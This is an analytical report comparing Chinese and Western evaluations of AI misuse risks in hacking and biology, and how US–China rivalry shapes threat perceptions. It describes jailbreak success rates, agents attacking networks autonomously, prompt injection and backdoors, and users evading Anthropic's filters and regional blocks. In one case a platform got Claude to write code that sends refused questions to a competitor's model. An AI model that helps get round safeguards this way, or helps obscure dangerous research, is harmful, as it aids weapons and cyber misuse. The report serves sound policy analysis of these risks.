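Capability scores also vary with the type of test, because a model can know a lot about hacking without being able to do it. In a year, the best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, which tests knowledge about cyberattacks, and from 25 to 40 on Cybench, which tests whether a model can solve practical hacking challenges.

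In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from harder or different tests in the new version, so comparing it with the earlier 31 per cent could overstate how much the danger had accelerated.

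### CAICT's coding tests and the ministry's plans

CAICT has published the most detailed official Chinese results on hacking. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it tested nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, and in July 2025 rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

The test set contains more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT built it by taking code from open-source projects, turning it into risky examples and applying 13 attack methods to produce malicious instructions. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code or explain it.

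The models were weakest when asked to write code from a description. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts could obtain working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When the testers used advanced prompt attacks, the models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of requests. They resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious use 53.7 per cent of the time.

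The 32.7 per cent figure is alarming, but it doesn't measure uplift. CAICT's description of the test set suggests that it gave the models prepared instructions and judged what a non-expert could have obtained, rather than recruiting non-experts. There was apparently no comparison group using a search engine, so some of the same code may have been easy to find online. Working code is also only one step in an attack.

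CAICT anonymises most of its results, which limits their use to a buyer or a foreign government.

In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The original covered content safety, resistance to attacks and application safety. The new version adds parts on agents, on sectors such as energy and finance, and on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and "misuse in dangerous domains". Three months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control only medium-low priority. The new version is the closest a Chinese government body has come to announcing regular tests for weapons misuse.

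CAICT's published results do not yet cover everything its new benchmark is designed to test. Its results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models. Its early results for 2026 cover agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would evaluate the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

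The industry ministry is planning another benchmark through a different institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). None of these headings refers to weapons or hacking, though the institute plans to test resistance to jailbreaks. It also plans to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in China's 2025 standard for generative AI services. The institute probably took its list of risks from that standard, because it wants the benchmark platform to support compliance.

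### Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are much closer to those of Western institutes. In 2025 it tested Chinese and Western models against its own framework in seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. Some recent models crossed the framework's yellow lines, but none crossed a red line.

The newsletter Import AI reports that in hacking tests, the more capable models explored systems well on their own and exploited simple flaws, but struggled with flaws that required more reasoning. No model completed an attack from start to finish. In biology, leading models beat human experts at finding errors in written laboratory protocols.

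The laboratory evidently did not think a model crossed its biological red line just by beating experts on a benchmark. That is reasonable, because finding a mistake in a written procedure is easier than carrying out the procedure.

The laboratory's February 2026 update to the evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also proposes ways to reduce the risks from attackers who exploit a model and from models that escape control.

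Researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also built PACEbench, because they thought existing hacking tests were too easy and artificial. A typical test gives the model one machine known to have a flaw. In PACEbench, the model faces several machines and doesn't know which are vulnerable. It may have to link several break-ins together, and it sometimes encounters real defensive software.

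The researchers tested seven frontier models in 2025. Some could exploit a single simple flaw, but performance fell sharply on networks of several machines, and none got past the real defences. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world hacking. That conclusion was soon outdated, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company.

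### What the American and British institutes found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, with three American models. The scores are percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
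| CTF-Archive (285 difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The gap between Chinese and Western models is wide in hacking and small in science. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old OpenAI model in overall ability. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

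In CAISI's refusal tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. An attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose would therefore get much more help than the results from the thirty requests suggest. Any test built from openly malicious questions can understate the help available to attackers in the same way.

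GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and its report includes general science questions but no test of dangerous biological ability. The report therefore offers no direct evidence of how useful GLM-5.2 would be to someone making a weapon.

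The two sets of models also had different protections. CAISI tested the American models' refusals with the filters that ordinary customers face, but it ran GLM-5.2 from the published weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can download GLM-5.2 but has to reach GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, though not as a measure of how carefully the two companies run their services. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it did not remove the refusals trained into the model, which a determined attacker could do.

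CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a multi-step attack against a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes judged Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

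The average number of steps completed is a rough measure, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The institutes' finding, as worded, also doesn't cover the large, well-defended networks of banks and ministries. PACEbench partly addresses this by including real defensive software, so the Chinese and Western tests could complement each other.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started to complete tasks that usually need more than ten years' experience. It also found that models beat PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. The first report from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI similarly found four models better than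 experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. This is the clearest case of Chinese and Western testers measuring nearly the same thing and finding nearly the same result.

### Does the help make a difference to a person?

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a large study of uplift before releasing a model. They describe it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

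They recruited people with a little scientific training, for example one college course in a relevant subject but no completed degree. The participants played the part of an attacker and wrote a plan for a CBRN attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. There were three groups:

- **Control.** Participants used only public tools, such as a search engine.
- **Model from the start.** Participants used the model to write a plan from scratch.
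- **Crossover.** Participants wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model's help on another.

Experts then graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which group had written them. The design measures help with starting a plan separately from help with improving one.

Some plans written with the model's help were rated as highly as an expert's instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In the other domains, expert-quality instructions did not give people a confirmed advantage over those with a search engine. This is a good reason to be cautious about any benchmark on which a Chinese or Western model "beats experts".

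The radiological result also concerns a risk that some policies leave out. OpenAI does not formally track radiological weapons, and TC260 left radiological material out of its list in 2024.

The study's written plans can't show whether participants could carry them out, and failure in the laboratory may be what mainly stops amateurs. The participants were also volunteers playing a role over a day or two, whereas a real attacker might persist for months. Studies of people working in a laboratory come closer to real conditions, even with harmless organisms. For biology and hacking, Concordia AI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have relied on benchmarks, which are much cheaper to repeat for each new model.

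Older studies are of little help in assessing current models. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND experiment that found no significant difference between teams planning a biological attack with and without a chatbot, but the experiment used models from the summer of 2023.

### Similar methods, different subjects

CAICT wrote in November 2025 that Chinese and foreign benchmarks overlap in method but differ in focus. It said foreign testers emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese testers concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

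This describes Chinese state bodies better than it describes Chinese testing as a whole:

| Tester | Hacking | Biology | Chinese law and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Ability and refusal | Ability and refusal | Not among its four domains |
| CAICT | Refusal of malicious coding requests | Could fall under the new "dangerous domains" part | Yes |
| Industry ministry's institute (planned) | Not among its six headings | Not among its six headings | Yes, under content safety and value alignment |
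| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Ability | Ability | Not among its seven areas |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Ability and refusal | Refusal, plus general science | No |

Concordia AI and CAISI have both used Cybench, and Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have both used a benchmark on errors in biological protocols. It would be easiest for the two governments to start by comparing results on public benchmarks like these. CAISI reasonably keeps its own refusal questions private, since developers could otherwise train models to pass, but this means Chinese testers can't repeat the test.

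Results from the same benchmark aren't always comparable. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics without a prompt recommended by its developer, and testers of dangerous abilities could easily differ over a detail like that. In a January 2026 report, CAICT complained that institutions' results were hard to compare because they had not agreed on methods, data standards or measures. It also acknowledged that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons is difficult to calculate. Benchmark scores can't provide that probability, because it also depends on how many people would try.

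The language of a test can also affect its result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that safety training can weaken when users write in languages other than English. A model that refuses a question in English may therefore answer it in Chinese, and an American and a Chinese tester could reach different conclusions about the same model. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) advises testers not to rely on translation alone, because the setting and likely threats also differ between languages.

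## Who is expected to misuse AI for biological or chemical weapons?

Chinese and Western officials both warn that terrorists could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. American officials and analysts also suspect state programmes in China, Russia and North Korea, and Chinese officials have accused the United States of dangerous work in its laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had evaded its controls to use its models for sensitive biology. These people were professional scientists, but Anthropic could not tell whether any of them was working on a weapon.

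### Individuals, groups and states

The Belfer Center, in *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, considers misuse by an untrained individual the most immediate danger. Such a person has the most to learn from a chatbot, which can search the literature, reason through a protocol and troubleshoot failed experiments. This partly replaces know-how that biologists acquire over decades. The individual would still need a laboratory, equipment, materials and a way to test the product, and would have to do all this alone and unnoticed. The Belfer Center thinks these physical obstacles still matter but are weakening.

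*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) raises a similar concern from a counterterrorism perspective. It cites a *New York Times* report on biosecurity experts who obtained very detailed suggestions from public chatbots. Because experts know which questions to ask and can spot wrong answers, their results show what information the chatbots will give out but don't establish what a beginner could do with it.

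A lone attacker may also be an expert. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at Fort Detrick, home of the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Such a person already has the knowledge, equipment and material, so safeguards designed for novices would make little difference.

An organised group can share the work, raise money and recruit trained people, though each extra member makes discovery more likely. AI could supply expertise the group lacks, or help its scientists find out why a process keeps failing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. Better troubleshooting might have helped its biological work,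 but the cult would still have had to produce enough material, keep it effective and release it.

A state programme already has laboratories, specialists and a legitimate reason to keep pathogens, so it has little use for basic advice, and controls on suppliers hardly affect it. AI could speed up its research or help it design new agents. The Belfer Center regards AI-assisted pathogen design as the most dangerous possibility in the long term. A state's scientists would still have to test whether a design works in living organisms, and its leaders would have to want a weapon that breaks a treaty, could provoke retaliation and might infect their own population.

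Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks this last obstacle is decisive. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He thinks AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but doesn't change the reasons not to use them.

Lewis's argument works best for states. An apocalyptic cult or a suicidal individual may not care about infection, and toxins don't spread from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo's failures also suggest that these weapons are not so easy to make. Lewis mentions only two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car. He omits the anthrax letters and, more importantly for China, Japan's use of biological weapons against Chinese cities and villages in the 1930s and 1940s, which gives Chinese officials their own historical reasons to worry about states.

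### Whom each side names

TC260 named extremists and terrorists in version 2.0 of its framework. Xiao Xi, who heads the school of international and public affairs at Jilin University, also warns of AI-enabled bioterrorism, according to AI Safety in China, because AI lowers the technical barriers to obtaining and reconstructing dangerous biological material. The danger is greater if someone has retrained a model to remove its safeguards, so the attacker Xiao describes could be running a private copy of a model.

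Chinese officials have given chemical weapons some separate attention. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but it did not mention AI in the section on biological weapons. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may simply have wanted to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

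Western developers long focused on novices. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. The Seoul ministers referred to non-state actors, as did Bessent when he first described the dialogue with China.

American security specialists also worry about misuse by states. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two ways in which Chinese AI threatens the United States. The Chinese state can use the models itself, or the models can spread to users around the world. The paper's concerns include biological weapons development. In its threat model, Chinese developers may be helping their own government and, unintentionally, anyone else who downloads their work.

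| Attacker | Named by Chinese sources | Named by Western sources |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | TC260's "extremists" could include individuals, but it has no separate category for them | OpenAI and Anthropic, in thresholds for people with basic scientific training |
| Terrorist group | TC260 in version 2.0; Xiao | The Seoul ministers; OpenAI |
| State programme | Foreign ministry officials, in accusations about American laboratories that do not depend on AI | The US State Department, on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran; CNAS, on China |

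### The American case against China

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. China joined in November 1984. Each year the US State Department reports on whether other countries are keeping to this and other arms treaties.

The Washington Times (2022) reported that the US State Department believes China carried out offensive work until 1987, about three years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and failed to disclose the full extent of that work. American officials also complained that Chinese officials had refused to meet about these concerns for the second year in a row. The department was more cautious about recent activity, writing that dual-use work in China "raise[s] concerns" about compliance.

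According to The Washington Times (2024), US intelligence suspected that the Chinese military was using research on marine toxins to develop weapons. The State Department did not publicly identify the toxins, but the newspaper pointed to a 2014 journal article, funded by a Chinese government foundation, that listed several toxins as potential biological weapons. The article is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because scientists working on antidotes and detection also need to know which toxins an enemy might choose.

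In April 2025, the U.S. Department of State added AI to its report *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), judging that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons (quoted in The Maine Wire, 2025). It also judged that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

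The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military was already using AI in this research. The quoted sentence supports only the weaker claim that China could do so, which officials could have written about any country with competent biologists and internet access. The State Department may have stronger secret evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

China rejects the accusations. After the 2024 report, embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu called the finding false and part of an American effort to invent threats as a pretext for containing other countries. In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that China has consistently supported the complete prohibition and destruction of all weapons of mass destruction. Neither response addresses the details of the toxin research.

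### The Chinese case against the United States

Chinese officials have made accusations of their own. In August 2021 China's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva asked the World Health Organization to investigate the US Army laboratory at Fort Detrick as a possible source of Covid-19. Supporters of the theory pointed out that American inspectors had halted some of the laboratory's research in 2019 because of safety failings.

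In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, including 26 in Ukraine. He called on the United States to explain the laboratories' work and allow international inspection. Chinese diplomats also blame the United States for blocking a system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

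The United States has funded work at public health and veterinary laboratories in former Soviet states, partly to secure pathogens and detect outbreaks. This funding does not show that the United States controls the laboratories, and neither funding nor control would show that their staff develop weapons. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. The 2019 shutdown at Fort Detrick is evidence of poor containment but does not connect the laboratory to the pandemic.

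The American accusations are more specific, because they include a particular kind of toxin research and an offensive programme with stated dates. But the public evidence on both sides is mostly about laboratories whose work could serve either defence or attack. Lewis cites the 1998 US bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan as an example of how badly a government can misread such evidence. Satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link the factory to weapons production.

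### Five cases at Anthropic and one at Google

Anthropic published its biological cases on 10 September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

- **Chikungunya.** Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The scientists wanted to alter this mosquito-borne virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.
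- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. The plan included genetic changes associated with spread through the air.
- **Orthopoxviruses.** A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. It concerned how this family of viruses, which includes smallpox, evades the immune system.
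- **Venoms.** A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could also paralyse.
- **Toxins.** A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

In all five cases, the users were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models, and they got round its blocks. Some also disguised the subject of their work. In the toxin case, the researcher asked for vague wording. In the chikungunya case, Claude helped to edit later documents in which the scientists emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost over those it had gained.

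Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions or exact techniques. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it feared that identifying them could put them at risk. This was a deliberate choice for biology. In the same publication, Anthropic named China, Russia and Yemen as the locations of people who had used Claude for conventional weapons.

Claude's help varied by case. Anthropic's filters limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mostly clerical. In the orthopoxvirus case, a much stronger model wrote the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. That could save a scientist a good deal of time, but the laboratory work would remain. The filters largely allowed the venom and toxin work because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could be catastrophic.

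The chikungunya case also shows the limits of what one company can do. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developers built a system to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. They used Claude to write much of the code by presenting the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

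The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a biological case two days before Anthropic reported its own. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton, who directs biological policy at an American non-profit, describes Google's case as involving a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. This user was much more open about the purpose than the scientists in Anthropic's case. Anthropic regards open malice as a likely sign of an unsophisticated attacker, so Google's case may be closer to the traditional picture of a novice, although a stated purpose is weak evidence of a person's training or of whether others were involved.

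### What the cases can and cannot establish

Some of the people who seek sensitive biological help from chatbots are professional scientists with laboratories and state funding, and they want help with advanced research. The five cases weaken the assumption that such users are mostly untrained people acting alone. A filter that blocks only basic questions about well-known weapons will miss much of what these scientists ask.

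But the cases can't show how common each kind of attacker is, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and new. When it later searched 30 days of activity, it looked specifically at users linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", so it was bound to find state-linked research. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A lone extremist whom the filters stopped at the first question would leave a much shorter record, and one who used a downloaded model would leave Anthropic no record.

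Intent is even harder to establish. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Klein still found it concerning that a military institution was doing this kind of research. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme in which most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If that could happen again, even an honest scientist might not know a project's purpose. This also makes suspicion hard to disprove, because harmless-looking research could belong to either an innocent project or a secret weapons programme.

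Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the cases do not show whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have good reasons to study them. The US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. Before reaching a judgement, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' funding and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

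Koblentz also suggests that the scientists may have evaded the block simply because they wanted the best tools for their careers. This is a strong objection, because any scientist in a blocked country has to evade the block to use Claude. Evasion is therefore weak evidence that someone is developing weapons rather than researching vaccines. A request to hide a toxin's identity is more suspicious, though a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished work or a state secret unrelated to weapons.

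Treating the venom case as evidence against China also risks circular reasoning. Anthropic found the research worrying partly because international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about that location, that class of toxins and the use of AI. Those concerns resemble the American findings on China, so a reader could easily conclude that the researcher was Chinese, though Anthropic did not confirm this. Even if the researcher was Chinese, the case would add little support for the original accusation, because that accusation had helped make the research look suspicious.

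Some American experts drew firmer conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He also said Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, so it was "imperative" to deny their researchers access to such capable models. Weber may know more than the public, but the published cases don't support his description of the scientists.

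### How rivalry could change what each side fears

Paxton published his article on 24 September 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Washington. He argues that how the US and Chinese governments see each other could create a biological weapons risk, even if AI adds little to what their scientists can do.

He starts from the premise that biological weapons are not obviously useful to a state, because they are slow and unpredictable. Whether a government wants them depends on its wider goals, such as security, prestige or regime survival, which change with its circumstances. Rivals can't easily observe such intentions, and they can't infer them from the tools a state has, because the same equipment and software are used for both medicine and weapons.

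Governments therefore rely on ambiguous signals. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and executives call for keeping China away from the best AI, and some prominent figures put the chance that AI ends humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Chinese leaders who hear both messages could see their exclusion as a threat, even if the United States reassures them. They might then reconsider whether the Americans want biological weapons.

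This could produce a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and both end up less safe. For example, China might expand its biodefence research in response to American AI, and American analysts might take this as evidence of a weapons programme.

Paxton describes a possibility and gives no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their minds in this way. But the Anthropic cases show how a similar process could work in the other direction. An American company blocks users in certain countries, scientists there use false identities to gain access, and American experts take the false identities as a sign of a secret weapons programme. If the government then tightens access, more legitimate scientists will have reason to hide their identities.

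In Xiao's argument, the attackers are terrorists, and the same rivalry between great powers over technology and influence weakens the trust that countries need to cooperate against them. Developing countries, for instance, struggle to get access to biological databases that matter for safety. Xiao wants more cooperation through the United Nations. Paxton's argument suggests that this would be hard, since the governments that need to cooperate may come to see each other as the attacker.

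### Can the two sides still cooperate against terrorists?

China and the United States have acted on a shared fear of terrorists before, despite their mutual suspicion. In 2004 both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which passed unanimously and requires every country to adopt and enforce domestic controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* explains that the resolution partly fills a gap left by the Biological Weapons Convention, which is an agreement between states.

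Governments can carry out duties like these without trusting each other. China can require its developers to filter weapons data, and the United States can require its laboratories to buy from careful DNA suppliers, regardless of what either thinks of the other's military research. Each country also benefits from the other's controls, because a pathogen released by terrorists could cross borders.

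China and the United States may still disagree about who the terrorists are. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists because for more than a decade it had seen no credible evidence that the group still existed. China continues to treat the group as a serious threat. A promise to keep AI from "terrorists" could therefore cover different people in each country.

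Cooperation is harder when it involves sharing information. To compare tests of AI's dangerous biological abilities, each side would have to reveal which questions it considers most sensitive, and a suspicious government could use those questions to guide its own weapons research. The two sides could more safely compare how well beginners perform harmless laboratory tasks with AI, though they would learn something only about amateurs and very little about state programmes.

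Lewis argues that any agreement requires the parties to share a perception of the threat and a belief that governments must act on it. He doubts that the second condition holds, because China seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development. He also suspects that China might negotiate to slow the United States down, noting that in past talks on conventional weapons China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Liu's remark about a pretext for containment reflects a similar suspicion of American motives.

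The remedies can also conflict. If terrorists are the main danger, the United States has a reason to help Chinese developers improve their safeguards, since a terrorist could use a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Weber's advice to keep the Chinese state's researchers away from the best models makes more sense if that state is the main danger. An American official who fears both would have to decide how much the United States can help China without aiding a weapons programme.

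This problem could arise with the incident channel that the two governments agreed in September. Suppose an American company found a case like the chikungunya project in China. If the users were extremists posing as scientists, American officials would want to warn the Chinese government quickly so that it could stop them. If the users worked for a secret state programme, the warning would reveal to that programme how the company had detected it. Anthropic could not determine whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, even after investigating, so officials might have to decide whether to send a warning without knowing which kind of attacker was involved.

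## Is the cyber worry about attacks on AI or attacks with AI?

Chinese and Western governments worry about both. TC260's 2024 risk catalogue dealt mainly with protecting AI systems and gave hacking with AI a single entry, but by 2026 hacking with AI had its own section. Western developers and legislators also address both, and American officials worry in particular that rivals will steal advanced models. The two sides have moved closer on attacks against infrastructure and on AI agents that break into systems on their own. They disagree about export controls and about who should have the best tools for defence, and that dispute intensified after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026.

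### Target or tool

An attack on AI targets the system itself. Someone may slip false material into its training data (poisoning), plant a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave (a backdoor) or copy its weights. An attack with AI uses the system as a tool against a victim, which may be a hospital that uses no AI. These attacks need different remedies. A developer can make theft harder by limiting which staff and machines can reach the weights. The hospital needs faster software updates and good backups, whoever owns the model used against it.

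One incident can be both an attack on AI and an attack with AI. Suppose a spy steals the weights of a model that is good at hacking. The theft is an attack on AI, but the spy can then remove the model's refusals and use it to attack other networks. Or suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant reads them and sends out the company's files. The attacker has manipulated the assistant and also used it to steal the files. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hacked a platform that stores other developers' models.

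### Sorting the entries in version 3.0

The cyber entries in TC260's latest framework fall under the two heads fairly neatly, with a few exceptions:

| Entry | What could happen | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Injection attacks | Hostile instructions get a model past its guardrails, or an attacker alters its weights or plants a backdoor | On AI, although a jailbroken model can then help with an attack |
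| Poisoned data | An attacker alters training data, or the documents, web pages and memories that a working system consults | On AI |
| Computing infrastructure | Flaws in chips or computing networks let someone steal weights, hijack training or interrupt a service | On AI |
| Components | Software libraries, plug-ins or tools contain flaws or backdoors | On AI |
| Supply chain | "Individual countries" cut off chips, software, tools or services | Loss of access, without any hacking |
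| AI agents | Hijacked credentials, poisoned tools or polluted memories let an attacker exploit an agent's access | Both |
| Spread of attack ability | People with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language | With AI |
| Lagging defences | Protection based on fixed rules and known samples stops working | With AI |
| Autonomous attacks | An agent breaks into a system while pursuing a legitimate task | With AI, but without a human attacker |

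The explanatory box on autonomous attacks links attacks on AI to attacks with AI. TC260 writes that if a model's isolation and monitoring are too weak, faulty reasoning or a bypassed safety mechanism can lead directly to real actions. Securing an AI system therefore also helps protect others from it.

The supply-chain entry differs from the others on the list because a country that stops selling chips has not broken into a system. The entry fits if security means keeping a system running, since losing access to chips or software updates may harm a developer as much as an attack on its servers. American officials defend the same export controls as a security measure.

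This worry predates the section on hacking. A summary of version 1.0 by Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, lists supply risks for chips, software, tools, computing power and data. Most of version 1.0's security headings concerned attacks on AI or interrupted supplies. Version 2.0 added material on both attacks on AI and attacks with AI. It introduced measures for open-source and supply-chain security, as Geopolitechs noted, and the warning about criminals who train malicious models.

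The balance therefore moved towards attacks with AI, mostly between versions 2.0 and 3.0, but the older concern about attacks on AI did not shrink. Version 3.0 still has more entries on protecting AI systems than on hacking with them.

### Why Western frameworks protect weights

Western frameworks separate the two concerns in another way. They use capability thresholds to address how well a model can attack, and security measures to stop outsiders from taking or altering it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published policies. Every policy METR studied for its original 2024 report used capability thresholds for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

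Attacks on AI and attacks with AI are connected, because a model that is better at hacking is more valuable to steal. OpenAI's High threshold triggers both stronger safeguards and stronger protection of weights, and the EU and Californian rules also cover both.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can misuse it without facing account bans, monitoring or filters, as they could with an open-weight model. Western developers therefore protect weights partly to prevent attacks with AI. TC260 lists stolen weights among the results of flawed computing infrastructure, but that entry does not cover what the thief might do with the model.

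Protecting weights doesn't stop a criminal from misusing a model through an ordinary subscription, and it is irrelevant once a developer has published the weights. That is probably one reason weight security gets less attention in China, where many leading developers release their models openly.

There is little to argue about in the basic engineering. NCSC and CISA's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024) is a Chinese edition of guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies on how to develop AI systems securely. Agencies from 16 other countries joined them, including Japan, South Korea, Chile and Nigeria, so the group extended well beyond the usual Western allies, but it included no Chinese agency.

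### Each side guards against the other

American officials, often with China in mind, guard against AI theft by adversaries and against backdoors in adversaries' models. The Trump administration has also floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to KrASIA. China calls the American accusations of AI theft "groundless", The Straits Times reports.

Chinese officials have started to protect their own models in similar ways. According to Reuters' reporting, as described in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), officials met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's most advanced models and using national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. By late October China had new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI told its readers that these did not mean the end of open weights.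 China's standards committee, meanwhile, lists other countries' export controls as a risk.

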